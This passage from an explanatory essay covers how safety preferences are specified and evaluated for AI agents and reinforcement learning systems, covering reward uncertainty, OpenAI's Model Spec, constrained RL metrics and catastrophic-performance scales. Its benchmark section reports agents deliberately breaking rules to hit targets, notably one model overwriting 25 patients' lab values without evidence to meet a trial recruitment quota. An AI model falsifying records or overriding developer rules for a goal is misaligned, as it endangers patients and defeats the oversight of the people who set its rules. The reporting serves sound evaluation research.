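Another way to represent disagreement is to keep several reward functions and draw one at random for each training example. Suppose half of them give 1 to the lock-picking instructions and −1 to a refusal, and the other half do the reverse. The expected reward is then 0 for both answers and any mixture of them, so the updates cancel on average and the model learns nothing about either.

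In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) observe that standard training on a distribution of rewards often collapses to average behaviour. Their alternative draws several answers to each prompt, takes the best score under each reward function, and then averages those scores. Suppose two reward functions each give 1 to a different answer and 0 to everything else. A model that always gives one of those answers scores 0.5. A model that splits evenly between them scores 0.75 with two draws, because the draws include the answer that a given function rewards three times out of four. They prove that the even split is the only optimum whenever there is more than one draw.

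This suits their purpose of keeping a model's answers varied when a question has several good ones, since a user can pick the best of three poems. It suits harmful requests much less well, because the objective rewards a model that gives dangerous instructions half the time and refuses the other half, and one harmful answer may be enough to do damage. If the locksmith answer earned 0.8 under both reward functions, always giving it would score 0.8. That is better than the even split with two draws, but with three draws the split scores 0.875.

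### Priorities written in words

Developers also write down how they want models to behave, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI organised the revised guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

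OpenAI's *Model Spec* settles many conflicts by authority, and its October 2025 edition already had a *chain of command* for reconciling instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), in the current arrangement OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that only the Spec itself can contain rules at the highest level, called root. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override the weakest defaults.

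The ranking between levels is strict, since no benefit to the user justifies breaking a root-level rule. Other passages set limits, much like a budget. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), a French news report, describes an example in which the model proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours before booking a business trip, and must then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user. In another example, a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

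These rules cover cases that would be hard to score in advance, and people can read and dispute them. But a ranking of authorities does not settle conflicts between values with the same authority. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. An instruction to minimise harm does not specify how much harm the model may accept for a given amount of help. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Newsroom America reports.

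### Agents with a target to hit and a rule to keep

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measures how agents behave when a written rule makes a written goal harder to reach. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent works with files and commands on a simulated computer. The system prompt sets out the agent's role and the rules, and the user's prompt gives it a task with a performance target.

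In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and may invite only those who meet the medical criteria. The user wants at least 50 invitations a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated these results as typing errors without any evidence and overwrote all 25 with lower values.

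Each scenario has two versions. One includes an order to achieve the target, and the other only makes clear that much depends on it. Four language models judged each run, except that no model judged its own runs. A run counted as a violation if the median verdict was that the agent had intentionally broken a rule. The table shows six of the 12 models tested.

| Model | All runs | Target ordered | Target only encouraged |
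|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 69.2% | 56.4% |

Nine of the 12 models broke rules in at least 25% of runs. The scenarios are artificial and deliberately tempting, and no human checked the verdicts, so these rates do not predict how often agents misbehave at work. Claude broke no rules, but with only 40 scenarios, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8%.

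Comparing the models is more informative, because they all received the same text. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a developer's rule outranks a user's target, yet GPT-5.5 broke the rule in about a fifth of its runs. Few of the violations came from misunderstanding. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, the 11 models with violations recognised 247 of the 298 violations as unethical.

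Written priorities therefore leave much of the trade-off to training. Li and colleagues compared older and newer models from nine families on the same scenarios. The newer model did better in five families, although some of those changes were within the margin of error. The violation rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20. Li and colleagues recommend training agents on cases where a rule and a target conflict, so that the agents learn to treat rules as limits on the available plans instead of penalties to weigh against success.

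## Judge whether the agent does what was specified

However a designer specifies a preference, they still have to check whether the trained agent follows it. The answer depends partly on the measure, since two reasonable measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. It is therefore best to choose the measure before seeing any results and to base it on the preference the agent was meant to follow.

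### Report each aim separately

A single score doesn't always show how an agent achieved it. In one task from the *CRAX* benchmark, an agent visits as many goals as it can in an arena with hazards. In a sample episode, an agent trained on reward alone reached 33 goals and drove through the hazards between them. Another agent, whose training switched to reducing cost whenever cost exceeded a set limit, went round most of the hazards but reached 31 goals, so it would rank lower if only goals were counted.

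Measuring only contact with hazards is just as misleading, because an agent that never moves can get a perfect score. Li and Zitnik saw a similar result when they adapted two rival methods, RbSL and AM-Lag, to their heart-cell simulation. From one starting state, RbSL reached the goal in every episode, in about four steps, and always passed through the same intermediate state. When they named that state as the hazard, RbSL never entered it but never reached the goal either. Li and Zitnik warn that their adaptation was crude, so the failure may not be due to the method itself. From a different starting state, naming a hazard raised RbSL's success rate from 59% to 100%, while the share of episodes that entered the hazard fell from 32% to 26%. Judged only by hazard contact, the agent that never reached the goal would rank above the one that always did.

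Researchers often recombine the separate scores to pick the best method. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) trained agents to move in varied ways, then tested whether the agents could use these skills to reach random goals in a room with four hazardous areas. They ranked five methods by success and by cost, then added the two ranks.

| Method | Reached the goal | Average cost | Sum of ranks |
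|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD (their method) | 98.5% | 6.7 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| SMERL | 75.6% | 9.5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

HaSD has the best rank sum, but only because SMERL and DIAYN are included in the ranking. Without them, the remaining three methods tie with a rank sum of 4. The separate success and cost scores are more useful. HaSD is better than SMERL and DIAYN on both, and the choice among the top three depends on how much success the user would give up for a lower cost.

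### Match the comparison to the preference

If nobody has fixed a balance between the aims, Pareto dominance is the natural way to compare methods. Li and Zitnik say one method dominates another if it is better on one aim and not significantly worse on the other. By this standard, their method RADT dominated the other methods in most settings and was never dominated. They prefer this to first checking whether a method stays within a limit on harm, because that check already gives avoidance priority.

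Pareto dominance rules out bad candidates but doesn't rank the rest. With the smallest box, for example, neither RADT nor AM-Lag dominated the other. Researchers can leave the choice between them open, but whoever deploys an agent must eventually pick one. A result of "not significantly worse" also needs careful interpretation, since a real disadvantage is easy to miss with only three training runs.

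If the designer set a limit on cost, agents that exceed it should be ruled out before anyone compares rewards. *CRAX* applies this rule to eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. P3O, an algorithm that raises its penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, had the highest reward of any algorithm within the limit on eight of the 24 combinations. No other algorithm led on as many, but P3O stayed within the limit on only 17. PPO with a multiplier stayed within it on 23 and had the highest reward on only two. A designer who can test several agents on the actual task should take the one with the highest reward within the limit, but a designer who has to pick an algorithm in advance may prefer PPO with a multiplier because it rarely exceeds the limit.

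Some limits apply to every episode instead of the average. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) handles these by counting the episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and stays within budget. This "safe goal count" is a single number that needs no weights, but it can give a different result from a budget on the average. Suppose the budget is 5. An agent whose cost is 0 in half its episodes and 9 in the other half averages 4.5, which is within budget, but at most half its episodes count as safe. An agent whose cost is 4 in 99 episodes and 500 in the hundredth averages almost 9, yet 99% of its episodes can count. Girstl and colleagues favour this insensitivity to extreme values because it makes the measure stable, but it is a disadvantage if the extreme episode is the one that matters.

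### When one entry is fatal

If a single wet tile destroys the robot, the run should end there and count as a failure. Li and Zitnik accept that this is the better test for strict hazards and repeated some of their maze experiments this way. The table gives their failure rates for the U-shaped maze, along with how often RbSL reached the goal when runs could continue after the agent entered a hazard.

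| Hazards | RADT: failure rate | AM-Lag: failure rate | RbSL: failure rate | RbSL: reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 11.3% | 12.7% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 33.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 56.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

With seven hazards, RADT looks better than AM-Lag only when runs can continue after the agent enters a hazard. Under that rule, RADT reached the goal in 83.2% of runs and AM-Lag in 77.7%, and both spent 12.7% of their steps in hazards. When the first entry ends the run, RADT fails slightly more often, but the difference is too small to show that AM-Lag is safer. Li and Zitnik give no error bars for these rates. If each comes from 180 runs, as in the robot-arm tests, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points. In a larger maze with two dead ends, the two methods' failure rates were within 3 percentage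 points of each other throughout.

The last column suggests that the failure rate counts only entries into hazards, so a run that avoids them but never reaches the goal isn't counted as a failure. With seven hazards, RbSL almost never reached the goal, and ending runs early can't make more of them succeed, yet its failure rate was only 62%. By this measure, an agent that stood still on safe ground would have a failure rate of zero. The better measure for a fatal hazard is the share of runs that reach the goal without entering a hazard. With seven hazards, the published figures only place this share between 24% and 41% for RADT and between 21% and 44% for AM-Lag, so they don't show which agent completes the whole task more often.

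Li and Zitnik argue that when failure rates are similar and high, time spent in hazards is more informative because it shows how well the agent behaves after an entry. That is reasonable for a construction zone, but if the first entry destroys the robot, what it would have done next is irrelevant.

### Vary the weight or the budget

Testing an agent at a single setting does not show how close that setting is to a sudden change in behaviour. On the slippery floor, the robot switches from the direct route to the detour at a puddle weight of about 1.45. A designer who tests only weights of 1 and 2 may assume that a weight between them will produce intermediate behaviour. The designer can check this by repeatedly testing the midpoint between two weights that give different routes. If the behaviour still jumps however close the two weights get, no weight will produce the intermediate behaviour,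 and the designer needs a budget or a policy that chooses at random.

Some agents take the weight as an input, which makes such tests easy to run. Hussonnois and colleagues trained one version of their agent with five weights on human preferences, each between 0 and 1. As the weight increased, the agent kept to safer areas and covered less of the room. It also behaved sensibly at untrained weights within that range, but not at weights outside it. A user who raises the weight beyond the trained range may therefore not get a more cautious agent.

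A weight that works on one task may also fail on a harder one. In *CRAX*, PPO with costs subtracted from the reward stayed within budget on seven of the eight easiest tasks, three of the medium ones and two of the hardest. With an adjustable multiplier, it stayed within budget on seven, eight and eight, respectively.

The designer should repeat the training before treating a difference as a jump. *CRAX* trained each method 20 times on the easiest tasks and calculated how uncertain the scores would have been with fewer runs. The 95% margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than 20 because the first few happened to agree. Ordinary training settings can also change how methods compare. On a block-pushing task, changing the setting that limits the size of each policy update raised the reward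 of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had been beating them.

### Change the hazards

An agent that avoids the hazards it trained with may have learned only a safe route. To find out, the designer should make the hazards larger, add more of them and move them onto the usual path. The designer can also repeat each test with the hazards removed from the agent's input but still counted in the score. If the agent doesn't touch them more often, it wasn't using that information.

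An agent that does well in a simple environment can become too cautious to complete its task in a more complex one. Girstl and colleagues tested agents in one, two and three connected rooms with hazards. In a single room, an algorithm called CPPO-PID, which uses a more elaborate multiplier, had one of the highest rates of safe success, over 80% by the end of training. With two rooms, it overreacted to the hazards and got stuck in corners. Their own method did better with two rooms, but they had tuned it for these tasks and ran most of the other methods with default settings.

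They also changed the shape of the hazard after training. Their agent learns where its actions lead separately from how undesirable each place is, so they could retrain only the second part. After learning to avoid a diamond-shaped hazard, the agent adapted quickly to a larger square one. It also found a route when they swapped the safe and hazardous areas. Retraining the whole network sometimes made the agent's paths worse, unless the agent had first seen random positions from all over the grid. Girstl and colleagues think this is because the agent had no useful information about areas it had always avoided.

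Li and Zitnik compared paths instead of rewards, because a new hazard can make the task itself easier or harder. A fall in reward may only mean that the safe route is longer. To account for this, they retrained AM-Lag on each new layout, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable there. When a hazard is unavoidable, the designer has to compare how long the contact lasts.

The form of the observations can make this kind of test easier than it looks. In the standard navigation tasks of Safety Gym and its successors, a lidar-like sensor gives the distance and direction of the goal from the agent. The goal moves between episodes, so an agent that keeps finding it seems able to reach any goal. Li and Zitnik point out that the sensor gives the same reading, distance zero, when the agent arrives at any goal. The agent therefore has to learn to reach only one observation, wherever the goal is.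 The same applies to hazards, which always appear as something nearby in some direction.

This is an advantage for a robot that will have the same sensor when in use, but it does not show that the agent can accept an arbitrary state as its goal. Some tasks also have no equivalent of the sensor, since a cell's target pattern of genes, for example, does not lie in any direction from the cell. To test the broader ability, the designer has to give the goal and hazards as coordinates or in some other form that differs each time. When Li and Zitnik used pictures of the maze instead of coordinates, RADT's success rate with one hazard fell from 93% to 62%.

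### Look for rare severe outcomes

An average can hide the worst episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) therefore reports how often an agent exceeds its budget separately from how far it does so. Suppose the budget is 25 steps in hazards. The agent described earlier, which spends 1,000 steps there in one episode out of 40, exceeds the budget in only 2.5% of episodes, but by 975 steps. An agent that always spends 26 steps there exceeds it in every episode, but by one step.

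Finding rare events takes many episodes. If an agent has no accidents in *n* independent episodes, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is 5% after 60 episodes and 0.03% after 10,000. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each method on 10,000 episodes, 1,000 from each of ten training runs. An episode counts as safe only if every state in it meets every constraint. The paper also reports the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst training run. The researchers use ten separate episodes to choose which version of each agent to keep. Choosing with the final test episodes would tend to favour a version that happened to be lucky in them.

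The designer also needs some way to grade how bad an outcome is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. The *baseline value* is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the expected return when what happens has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the sequence of states that the shortest computer program can generate without any information about the reward. In the building game Minecraft, such a program might fill every block of the world at random or leave it all empty, so any city that players had built would be gone. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

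V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

In Marklund and colleagues' example on a small grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected return of 5.85 has lost a quarter of the difference, so its performance is 0.25-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than the baseline, but only slightly. The usual comparison with the best possible agent can't separate these cases, because a helpful but imperfect agent also falls short of the best. Marklund and colleagues also don't use the worst possible outcome as a reference point, because it represents a malicious agent and they are concerned with agents that do damage as a side effect.

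Their definition grades expected return, so it doesn't detect rare disasters. On the same grid, an agent that returns 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0 in the other has an expected return of 9.9. This is above the baseline, so by this definition its performance isn't catastrophic at any level. A tester can avoid this problem by applying the scale to each episode. The orthogonal value is hard to calculate outside toy examples, and for Minecraft the argument is informal. The baseline is often easier to estimate and is enough to distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one.

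### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | The hazard penalty outweighs the goal, the budget is too tight, or the designer chose the agent by its hazard score alone | Lower the penalty or loosen the budget, and see whether the agent sets out |
| Rushes through the hazard | The penalty is too small, each step of delay costs too much, or a short time limit rules out the detour | Compare the scores of the two routes by hand, then allow more time |
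| Swings between routes during training | The multiplier keeps crossing the value at which the two routes tie | Plot the multiplier and the cost together, and test several saved versions |
| Ignores a new hazard | The hazard's position or size is not an input, or the training data had too few examples of entering and avoiding hazards | Remove the hazard from the input and see whether the path changes |
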